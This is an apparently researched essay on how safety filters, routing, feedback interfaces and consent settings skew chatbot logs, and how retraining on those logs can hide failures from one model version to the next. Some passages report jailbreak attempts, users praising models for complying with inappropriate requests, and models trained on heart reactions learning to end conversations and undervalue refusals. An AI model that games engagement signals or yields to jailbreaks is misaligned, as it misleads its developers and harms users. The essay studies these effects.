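A company can also change a model's behaviour by editing the system prompt, which leaves the weights and usually the model's name unchanged. Ai2, the research institute that hosts WildChat, reports that GPT-4's replies gave its version correctly in ChatGPT's web interface but sometimes gave it as GPT-3 in WildChat. The WildChat conversations came through the API, which lets developers use a model in their own software. Ai2 suggests that a system prompt or other hidden context in the web interface could explain the difference. A log that stored only the model's name would list conversations from both sources as GPT-4.

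Once a patch is in place, the log no longer records how the model behaves without it. Comparing conversations from before and after the patch does not isolate its effect either. When OpenAI patched GPT-4o to reduce flattery, for instance, users may already have read about the problem and started testing for it.

When developers correct a flaw with an instruction in the system prompt, what the next model learns depends on whether its training examples include that prompt. If they do, the model learns how to behave under the instruction, and the flaw may return when someone removes it. If they don't, the model learns the corrected behaviour as its default. Developers may want the correction in the weights rather than the prompt, but a temporary instruction would carry over in the same way. If a company told its assistant to avoid a topic for one week, the next model could learn to avoid it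 permanently, and developers reading the log would find no reason for it.

### Moderation in public chat datasets

Public datasets give some idea of how much two classifiers can differ. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran both OpenAI's Moderation API and Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, over the conversations in *WildChat*.

| | Moderation | Detoxify | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
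| User turns flagged | 6.05% | 8.12% | 3.73% | 10.46% |
| Chatbot turns flagged | 5.18% | 3.91% | 2.50% | 6.58% |

The researchers checked examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so either tool alone would have missed many real cases. If a product had used Moderation to filter these chatbot replies, Detoxify would still flag about 1.5% of the remaining replies. But a developer who measured the filtered log with Moderation would find a failure rate of zero, because Moderation had already removed everything it could detect.

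A classifier's errors may also vary by topic, and WildChat has much more evidence about some topics than others. Sexual content accounted for 88.51% of the user turns that Moderation flagged. The share of toxic chatbot turns dropped sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI model update on 27 June.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* on their own website, where people talked with 25 models. They tried to remove conversations containing personal information but deliberately kept unsafe ones, and they attached OpenAI's moderation output to every message. The moderation tool flagged 54,427 conversations, about 5%. They expect the true figure to be higher, because they found many potentially harmful conversations that the tool had not flagged. They also built a test from 110 messages, most of them toxic,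 that one version of the tool had not flagged. The next version scored 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4 scored 0.71. The test was designed to be hard, so these scores do not show how well either performs on ordinary messages.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) points out that differences between models do not come from different detectors, because the same classifier labelled the whole dataset. The rates still may not match those of an ordinary product, because many LMSYS users came to test and compare models, which brings in more adversarial prompts. Similarly, Ai2 notes that anonymity may encourage WildChat users to have conversations they would avoid on a service that requires registration.

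Researchers who use these datasets sometimes filter them further. Before drawing their sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations, Potts and Sudhof excluded those that consisted only of an immediate refusal, along with any tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. These exclusions suit a study of everyday failures, but readers can learn little from the resulting failure counts about how the models handled dangerous requests.

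### Selective labels

Courts and lenders have a similar problem with their records. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) describe cases in which a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. In their main example, bail, a court finds out whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge releases that person, and released defendants are not a random sample of the defendants a judge sees.

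Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of 1,000 similar ones. Researchers start with the lenient judge's 900 and treat the 100 that a predictive model rates riskiest as if they had been jailed. The outcomes for the remaining 800 are known because the lenient judge released them all. If 60 of them missed their hearings, compared with 80 of the strict judge's 800, the model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

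Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied this reasoning to bail decisions in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They estimated that using a model's rankings could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

When an output filter blocks some replies, the log contains user reactions only to the replies it released. This makes a stricter filter much easier to evaluate than a looser one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, found the same imbalance in data from a small-loans company. Repayment records showed whether an AI system would have been right to reject loans that officers had approved, but there were no such records for loans that the system would have approved and officers had rejected.

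Without further assumptions, researchers can only give a range for the missing outcomes. Suppose a looser version of the two-type filter would release 1,000 of the drafts the current one blocks. If nobody has read those drafts, any number of them could be harmful, from none to all, so the total number of harmful replies delivered could be between 890 and 1,890.

D'Amour also observes that the visible and invisible errors can affect different people. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses money and the default appears in the data. A wrongful rejection harms the applicant, but the data do not show the error. Similarly, a wrongful block harms a user with a legitimate question, and the log contains no good answer for that user to praise.

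The filter problem is in some ways easier than the bail problem. Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, but a company can store a blocked draft and have someone grade it. The grade shows whether the draft was harmful, though not how the user would have reacted. If an input filter blocked the prompt before the model answered, a developer who kept the prompt can have the model answer it later. A judge may also rely on impressions that aren't in the file, whereas developers know what information an automatic filter used and can rerun it on old messages.

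Knowing the filter's inputs is not enough to correct for the bias it introduces. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for selection bias often fail when past decisions determine which cases get labels, even without hidden factors. For example, if a filter always blocks a certain kind of reply, the delivered record contains no examples of that kind for a correction to use.

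Contraction requires decision-makers that differ in leniency, so it doesn't work with a single filter that has a fixed threshold. A company would need to run two versions of the filter, one more lenient than the other, on similar traffic. The framework that D'Amour discusses assumes that each outcome depends only on the decision in that case, not on how the decision was made or what happened in other cases. Conversations can violate this assumption, because a visible block can change the user's next message and their opinion of every later reply.

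### The pneumonia model

A safety measure can distort a record even when every outcome is visible. In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One program learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk on the same case, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get care faster.

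Using this rule to decide whom to admit would have denied asthma patients the treatment that had kept them alive. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but the researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler method. Although the logistic regression model had learned the same mistake, they could find its weight for asthma and correct it. They could not tell what other mistakes of this kind remained in the neural networks.

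Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer but still interpretable model to data on 14,199 of the patients. Asthma again appeared protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

Routing and filtering can make a risky topic look safe in a chatbot's log. If conversations about suicide go to a more careful model and pass through a stricter filter, they may show a lower rate of bad replies than conversations about cooking. A developer who took that low rate as a measure of the default model's risk might relax the protections that produced it.

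The hospital data also show how a missing value can look like a normal one. The heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of the patients, and no recorded values were between 40 and 120. Apparently 0 meant either that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. An unflagged message in a chatbot log is just as ambiguous unless the log also records whether the classifier ran.

The comparison has limits. Intensive care changed whether patients died, but the hospitals recorded deaths either way, whereas a filter can change the outcome and also remove the case from the record. A reward model is also harder to correct. Caruana and colleagues could set the weight for asthma to zero because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous. A reward model built on a large language model has no single weight for suicide, and developers may not know which of the patterns it has learned are false.

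However, chatbot developers can generate a draft without the safety measures and grade it without showing it to anyone. The doctors had no comparable option, because withholding treatment from patients to collect better data would usually be unethical.

### When the filter is permanent

A company might answer that filtered data are the right data to train on as long as the filter stays in place, because users see only what it lets through. On this view, the company should train on the failures that reach users. In the two-type example, that means concentrating on the 800 subtle cases and leaving the blatant ones to the filter.

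The pneumonia case partly supports this view. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) says that the uncorrected model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to predict what will happen to patients under the care they normally receive. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) similarly measured failure rates of OpenAI models with the full set of safety measures running. They note that the results describe the deployed system rather than the model in isolation. The deployed system is the right thing to measure for predicting what ChatGPT's users will encounter.

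But the argument depends on the filter continuing to catch the same share of each kind of failure, and an update can change those shares. Suppose a new version catches more of the subtle harm than before (60%) but less of the blatant harm (95%). It would let through 400 subtle cases and 450 blatant ones. The total would fall slightly, from 890 to 850, but there would be five times as many blatant cases.

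The filter's catch rate can change even if the filter stays the same. If the next model phrases harmful replies differently and the filter catches 90% of 9,000 blatant ones instead of 99%, the number delivered rises from 90 to 900. Repeated retraining on filtered logs could cause such a shift.

The argument also holds only if everyone uses the model through the same filter. Companies often offer one model through their own app, an API and other firms' products, and the protections can differ. WildChat's chat pages, for example, used OpenAI's models through the API, so a log from ChatGPT's website would have been unreliable evidence of how the models behaved on those pages.

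Training only on filtered data is hardest to justify when a company plans to publicly release a model's weights, because people who run the model themselves can leave out the filter, the router and the system prompt. In the two-type example, all 10,000 harmful replies would then reach users, about 11 times as many as before, including 100 times as many blatant ones.

The remaining protection is what training has built into the weights, and this varies widely. Zheng and colleagues tested several models from 2023 on the same 50 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 16% of the replies from Llama-2-13B-chat, an open-weight model with safety training. It flagged 66% from Vicuna-13B and 74% from Alpaca-13B, which are open models without such training. A company training a model for open release would need many examples of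 blatant failures, and most of those are in the drafts that its filter blocked.

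## How do product design and consent settings decide whose reactions are recorded?

A reply that passes every filter becomes preference data only if someone reacts to it and the company is allowed to train on that reaction. The interface affects who reacts and what they mean by it. Account settings and contracts determine which reactions the company can use.

### Hearts on Meta AI

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Hearts clustered in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them at the end of a conversation.

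The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get hearts. They counted every message without a heart as a negative, and raised the share of examples with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough positives to learn from. Because hearts are so rare, a missing heart is weak evidence about quality. Even if users liked only half of the chatbot's messages and gave hearts only to those, 99.8% of the liked messages would have no heart.

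Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score was a good predictor of the change in how often real users gave hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. Han and colleagues then trained Llama models with different weights on this score, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
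|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts at the end of conversations they enjoyed, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart in the training data. The two models trained on hearts learned to end conversations. With the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

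The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. Filtering out these examples helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted which new users would return. When a user's share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But this is a correlation, and we can learn little from it about the many satisfied users who never press anything.

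Those users are also hard to study with surveys. *Constraining Participation* (2024) argues that ChatGPT's feedback features amplify some perspectives and marginalise others. Its survey covered people who had submitted feedback, so it can describe how they use the buttons but not why others ignore them.

### Comparisons, menus, memory and follow-up questions

A screen that shows two answers side by side removes some of this self-selection, because the company chooses which replies users are asked to judge. The results still depend on which users respond, and a user in a hurry may click the shorter answer or skip the question. If both answers are wrong and the screen has no option for that, the log still records the one the user picks as the better answer.

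A site's purpose also affects whose reactions are recorded. Many LMSYS users came to test models, and Liu and colleagues found that their conversations were shorter than those in WildChat and contained more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. People testing a model may care less whether an answer would work in practice.

A model menu sorts users before they give any feedback. Someone who opens the menu and picks a slower reasoning model probably has a harder question and higher expectations than someone who stays with the default. These differences confound any comparison of the two models' ratings, just as question difficulty does when a router chooses the model. Switching models is also a signal, and OpenAI used it to train the GPT-5 router. If a redesign hides the menu, users will switch less often even if their opinions of the models stay the same.

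A chatbot with memory can give two people different answers to the same question. Suppose it remembers that a user has a nut allergy, so it leaves the almonds out of a cake recipe, and the user gives the answer a thumbs-up. If the training record contains only this conversation, it doesn't include the reason for the omission, and the reward model may learn to score recipes without nuts higher.

When a user rates a reply from Claude, Anthropic stores the whole conversation and any custom style or conversation preferences, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?*. The stored record excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copied it into the chat. If a user gave a thumbs-down because Claude misread a contract in a connected folder, the record would not contain the contract, so a reviewer could not confirm the mistake.

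Engagement prompts, such as a closing question that offers more help, affect any pipeline that takes its labels from the user's next message. Suppose 60% of users reply when an answer ends with a question and 40% reply when it doesn't. With 1,000 equally good answers of each kind, the log would contain 600 possible labels for answers with a closing question and 400 for those without. Many of the extra messages would just answer the chatbot's question. The models that Han and colleagues trained on hearts asked fewer such questions, so a log of their conversations would contain different follow-up messages too.

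### What the next message can teach

Liu and colleagues tested whether these follow-up messages are useful for training. They began by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. They counted four kinds of message as negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information.

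Under this broad definition, feedback was common, appearing in 30 of the 34 second messages from WildChat and 43 of the 74 from LMSYS. By contrast, Peng and colleagues found no clear opinion in 82% of their WildChat messages. The samples differ, but so do the definitions of feedback, and a feedback rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

For larger samples, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. On the fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. The results from the larger samples therefore describe the feedback that this model could recognise.

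Praise was an unreliable sign of a good answer. In both datasets, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers saw that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise also had the lowest quality scores, because many came from people who were trying to jailbreak the model and encouraged it as they went. In WildChat they had the highest scores, perhaps because users were praising good answers to challenging requests. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies in every group, so they explain little of the negative feedback.

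Because praise was suspect, Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies to the requests, either from scratch or with the user's complaint in view, and the researchers trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations at a time. They compared this with KTO, a training method that uses single replies labelled good or bad. MT-Bench consists of 80 short two-part questions, while WildBench contains longer and more complex requests from real users. The results for training on WildChat data were:

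| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Original replies, labelled by praise or complaint (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New replies written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

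Mistral's large gains came mostly from imitating a stronger model, since training on random requests worked about as well as training on those that drew complaints. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised Mistral's and Vicuna's scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench, where Vicuna did worse than with no training. Using the complaint also lowered both models' WildBench scores with LMSYS data. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

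Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply to this work in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that user feedback is useful and that AI judges fail to notice the improvement. They had Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B revise flawed replies, with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, feedback raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the issue, a stronger AI judge preferred that revision in just 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's.

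The figures from real conversations are less certain than they look. Another AI model judged success by whether the revision addressed the feedback, which favours a reviser that has read it. Human annotators agreed only weakly with these verdicts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was much higher, at 0.81, on a second set of examples in which the researchers had planted the errors. On that set, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the judge chose the only corrected reply in 54.6% of cases.

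These results make it plausible that Liu and colleagues underestimated the value of the feedback, because AI models scored both of their benchmarks. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback helps repair the reply it refers to. They did not train a model on the repaired replies, so the drop on WildBench remains unexplained.

The researchers also found that many complaints apply only to the person who made them. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a model trained on that correction could start giving vegan recipes to everyone. An AI model judged that only 47.9% of the feedback should apply to all users who ask the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the verdicts in a sample.

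### ImplicitRM and the meaning of silence

Meta's reward model treated a missing heart as a negative. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM that tries to work out what silence means in each case. Take copying as the signal. Let $Y = 1$ if the user copies the reply, $Y^* = 1$ if the user truly likes it, and $T = 1$ if the user is disposed to act on such a preference in that situation. The method assumes that

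$$Y = Y^* \cdot T,$$

so a copy occurs only when the user both likes the reply and acts. Every uncopied reply then belongs to one of three hidden groups, and copied replies form a fourth.

The mix of groups depends on the setting. Suppose users like 60% of replies to factual questions and 60% of replies in casual chat, but $T = 1$ for 90% of the factual replies and 10% of the casual ones.

| Group | Likes the reply ($Y^*$) | Acts ($T$) | Copy recorded ($Y$) | Share of uncopied factual replies | Share of uncopied casual replies |
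|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 | 78% | 4% |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13% | 57% |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9% | 38% |

Users here usually disliked the factual answers they didn't copy, but they liked most of the uncopied casual replies. A reward model that counted every uncopied reply as disliked would learn to undervalue casual conversation.

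ImplicitRM trains two estimators together. For each prompt and reply, $\hat{p}$ estimates the probability that the user likes the reply and $\hat{t}$ the probability that the user acts. Both are small networks on top of the same frozen language model. Leaving out a small constant added for numerical stability, the current estimates give each example two soft labels:

$$w = Y + (1-Y)\,\frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{t})}{1-\hat{p}\,\hat{t}}, \qquad v = Y + (1-Y)\,\frac{\hat{t}\,(1-\hat{p})}{1-\hat{p}\,\hat{t}}.$$

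The label $w$ is the estimated probability that the user liked the reply, given whether they copied it, and $v$ is the corresponding probability for acting. A copied reply gets 1 for both. In the example, an uncopied casual reply gets 0.57 for liking. Training moves $\hat{p}$ towards $w$ and $\hat{t}$ towards $v$, then recalculates the labels. Wang and colleagues derive this procedure by maximising a lower bound on the log-probability of the observed copies. After training, $\hat{p}$ serves as the reward model.

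The main theorem is that the training loss for $\hat{p}$ is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would calculate from every user's true preference, if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. This condition is very hard to meet, because the true group probabilities depend on how likely users are to like each reply, which is what the method is meant to learn.

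Copies alone cannot establish that the condition holds. Suppose that, for some kind of reply, users like 60% and act on 50%, so they copy 30%. Estimates of 50% for liking and 60% for acting also predict that users copy 30%. Starting from these wrong estimates, the average label for liking is

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.7} = 0.5,$$

so training leaves the wrong estimate where it is. The same is true of any pair of estimates with the correct product. To separate liking from acting, a developer needs outside evidence about when users act, or justified limits on the patterns that the two estimators can learn.

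The proof also assumes that, for a given prompt and reply, whether the user acts does not depend on whether they like the reply. It further assumes that copying a reply always means approval, although someone might copy a bad answer to show a colleague. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misclicks would violate this second assumption.

On each of three datasets, ImplicitRM had the highest $R^2$ of all the methods tested. $R^2$ measures how well the estimates match the true labels. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the estimates are no better than always predicting the average label.

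| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Simple propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best competing method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Simple propensity weighting gives more weight to cases that were unlikely to be recorded. It did worse than the basic approach on HelpSteer and only slightly better on the other two datasets. The researchers had to adapt it by treating a lack of feedback as dislike, so it kept the error that ImplicitRM is designed to remove. ImplicitRM's lead over the best competing method was modest, and some others had a smaller average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

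Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM by simulating missing feedback in datasets where every reply already had a label for helpfulness, overall quality or severity of harm. Their simulated user always acts after a liked reply and acts half the time after a disliked one, which contradicts the independence assumption in the proof. They then hid or revealed liked replies at random to control how many had visible feedback. As they describe it, neither step makes users less likely to give feedback on some topics than on others, which was the problem that motivated the method. The experiments therefore show that ImplicitRM can recover preferences hidden in this way, but results on product logs could be quite different.

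The simulation also affects the safety results. Wang and colleagues used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 0.926 for safety on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests, with ImplicitRM and 0.838 when silence counted as dislike. The hidden preference in that dataset was the harm-severity label. In a real log, a user who has jailbroken a chatbot may well copy the harmful answer, and a method that perfectly recovered this user's preference would reward that answer.

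### Consent as selection

A user's reaction can also be missing because the company isn't allowed to train on it. In late 2026, the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differed for personal accounts but were similar for business accounts.

For ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, data sharing is on unless the user turns it off, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Since a 2025 policy change, Anthropic has asked users to choose whether to share their data. New users choose when they sign up, and existing users had to choose by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Users still had this control in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Google trains on Gemini chats while the Keep activity setting is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. In March 2025 the equivalent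 setting was on by default for adults, while users under 18 could choose to turn it on, according to Google.

| Company | Chats on personal accounts | Temporary or incognito chats | Business accounts | What a rating can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Used unless the user opts out | Not used | Not used by default | The whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic | Used if the user allows it | Not used | Not used by default | The whole conversation |
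| Google | Used while Keep activity is on | Not used | Not used without permission | The last 24 hours of chats, even with Keep activity off |

Business accounts are probably the largest systematic gap. By default, OpenAI excludes data from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and healthcare workspaces and from its API, though API customers can choose to share data, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google excludes data from business, education and public-sector customers of Workspace. A training log built under these defaults will contain homework and cover letters from personal accounts, but few documents from inside a hospital or a law firm. It will therefore contain few examples of the model failing on such documents, even if it fails on them often.

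Ratings from business users follow different rules. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that rating a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may make it available for training, but the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch off the rating buttons for everyone. Google does not use Workspace feedback to train the models behind Workspace's AI features. One administrator's decision or one contract clause can therefore keep the reactions of thousands of employees out of the training data.

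Temporary chats are likely to keep sensitive subjects in particular out of the log. Google suggests using them for information users do not want Gemini to remember. It also warns people who keep the activity setting on not to enter anything confidential they would not want a reviewer to see. If people follow this advice, questions about illness, debt or a failing marriage will be rarer in the log than in actual use.

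Some features require users to share their chats. For example, Gemini can't use a remote browser to carry out tasks, or connect to Google Workspace, unless Keep activity is on. People who want these features will therefore be over-represented in the logs compared with people who only ask questions.

The company still receives some conversations from people who opted out, because they rated them, but these are a skewed sample. Suppose a group of such users has 1,000 conversations, of which 100 go badly, and they rate 10% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. The company receives 10 bad conversations and 9 good ones, so the apparent failure rate is 53% instead of 10%. A developer who compared this group with users who share everything could conclude that privacy-conscious people get much worse answers.

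Companies also make exceptions to consent settings for safety work. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, even if the user has not agreed to training. Whatever the user's general setting, OpenAI may use content from sessions in Daybreak, its programme for sensitive security work, to strengthen its protections against cyber misuse. Models that detect abuse can therefore be trained on data from people whose ordinary conversations are never used to train the assistant.

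Consent also affects how long companies keep conversations. Anthropic keeps data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. If researchers discover a failure a year after it began, most of the conversations they can examine will come from users who agreed to training.

None of the three companies' terms gives the share of users who opt out or compares their conversations with everyone else's. The rules show which accounts and chats are missing. People who opt out probably care more about privacy, but it is unknown whether they also ask different questions, encounter different failures or prefer different answers. A company could learn part of this by comparing the two groups' plans, languages and amount of use, if its privacy rules allow it. To find out whether they prefer different answers, it would need to recruit people who normally opt out and ask them to judge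 replies for a study.

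## How can retraining on these logs hide failures from one model to the next?

The gaps described so far occur within a single log, but they can build up when a company trains a series of models, each on the previous model's log.

The loop begins when a model fails and the company adds a filter, a cap or a router to protect users. The failure then becomes rare in the log or disappears from it, so training the next model on that log does little to correct the failure. The company also judges the new model by the same log, finds hardly any failures of that kind and turns to other problems. Users don't complain, because the protection is still working.

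### Three rounds of retraining

Suppose a model has two types of failure, A and B, each in 2% of its drafts. A filter blocks every draft with failure B and none with failure A. Each retraining halves the rate of any failure that appears in the log and leaves other rates unchanged. The rates below are shares of all drafts.

| Model | Type A | Type B | Logged failure rate | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
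| Original | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| After round 1 | 1% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| After round 2 | 0.5% | 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| After round 3 | 0.25% | 2% | 0.25% | 2.25% |

The logged rate falls by 87.5%, but the true rate falls by only 44%. If the company then removes the filter, users will see failures at nine times the logged rate. Removing it before retraining would only have doubled the rate. After ten rounds of retraining, the true rate would be about a thousand times the logged rate.

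Training against A may also change B. If each round also cut B by a fifth, the true rate after three rounds would be 1.27%, about five times the logged rate. If B grew by a tenth each round instead, the true rate would be 2.91%, nearly twelve times the logged rate.

The log can also lead the company to choose the wrong model. Suppose it has two candidates to replace the original. One halves A and leaves B unchanged, and the other cuts both by 30%. The first has a logged rate of 1% and a true rate of 3%, while the second has a logged rate of 1.4% and a true rate of 2.8%. A company that relies on the log will release the first, even though the second fails less often.

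### When one tool both filters and grades

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the same tool is used for both training and evaluation. Perspective API, a free Google service that closes at the end of 2026, scores how toxic a text is. Of the 241 papers reviewed, 29 used it to remove toxic text from training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models.

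Perspective, a toxicity classifier, too often flags African-American English and writing by or about LGBTQ people. Filtering training data with it therefore removes a disproportionate amount of such text, and models trained on the remainder may handle that text worse. If developers then grade those models with Perspective, they will not see this loss in the scores. A model that has learned Perspective's errors may even score well, because Perspective makes the same errors when grading it.

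Hartmann and colleagues based their account of this loop on qualitative evidence and did not measure how much an error grows from one stage to the next. Other researchers have measured how much results depend on the scoring tool. When they rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 models on a toxicity benchmark changed.

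General tests of ability may not reveal such effects either. In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) fine-tuned the same model on equal amounts of data chosen by different automatic rules, such as preferring high-quality examples or a wide range of topics. Some of the resulting models had statistically indistinguishable accuracy on tasks but differed sharply in how often they refused, how long their answers were and how readily they agreed with users. The researchers could predict the direction of these changes from the kinds of examples each rule favoured. A safety filter also selects examples, so training on a filtered log could cause similar changes.

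### When loops settle and when they run away

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied what happens when developers keep retraining in such a setting. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the data that result from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. Each round chooses the parameters that minimise the average loss $\ell$ on the data from the previous model:

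$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

$\varepsilon$ measures how much the data shift when the model changes, $\beta$ limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance to less than a thousandth of its initial value.

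Without such a limit, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 0 and 1 forever.

The theorem offers little assurance about chatbots. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails, and the theorem requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, which a large neural network's loss does not. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a newer result that holds however strongly the model affects the data. It applies to training methods whose average loss approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. With such a method, choosing at random among all the versions produced so far is approximately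 stable, even if no single version is.

Retraining can also converge to the worst possible model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs such a case. In a one-dimensional version, the data point is $z = 0.75\,\theta$ and the loss is $-\theta z + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$. Each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so $\theta$ approaches zero. But the deployed model's loss is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at zero. The paper compares a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, whose ideas seem right only because the people nearby repeat them.

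The three-round example also settles, with A close to zero and B still at 2%. By then the log contains almost no failures, so further retraining changes almost nothing. The filter removes B from the data, so a model could have the lowest loss on its own log no matter how often it produces B.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that uses the crimes its patrols find to decide where to patrol next. One officer patrols two districts, and an urn holds red balls for one and black balls for the other. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in. If the two districts have equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols is random and depends on the starting balls, so patrols don't settle at an even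 split. If the rates are 10% and 11%, every patrol eventually goes to the district with the higher rate, although a share proportional to its crime rate would be about 52%.

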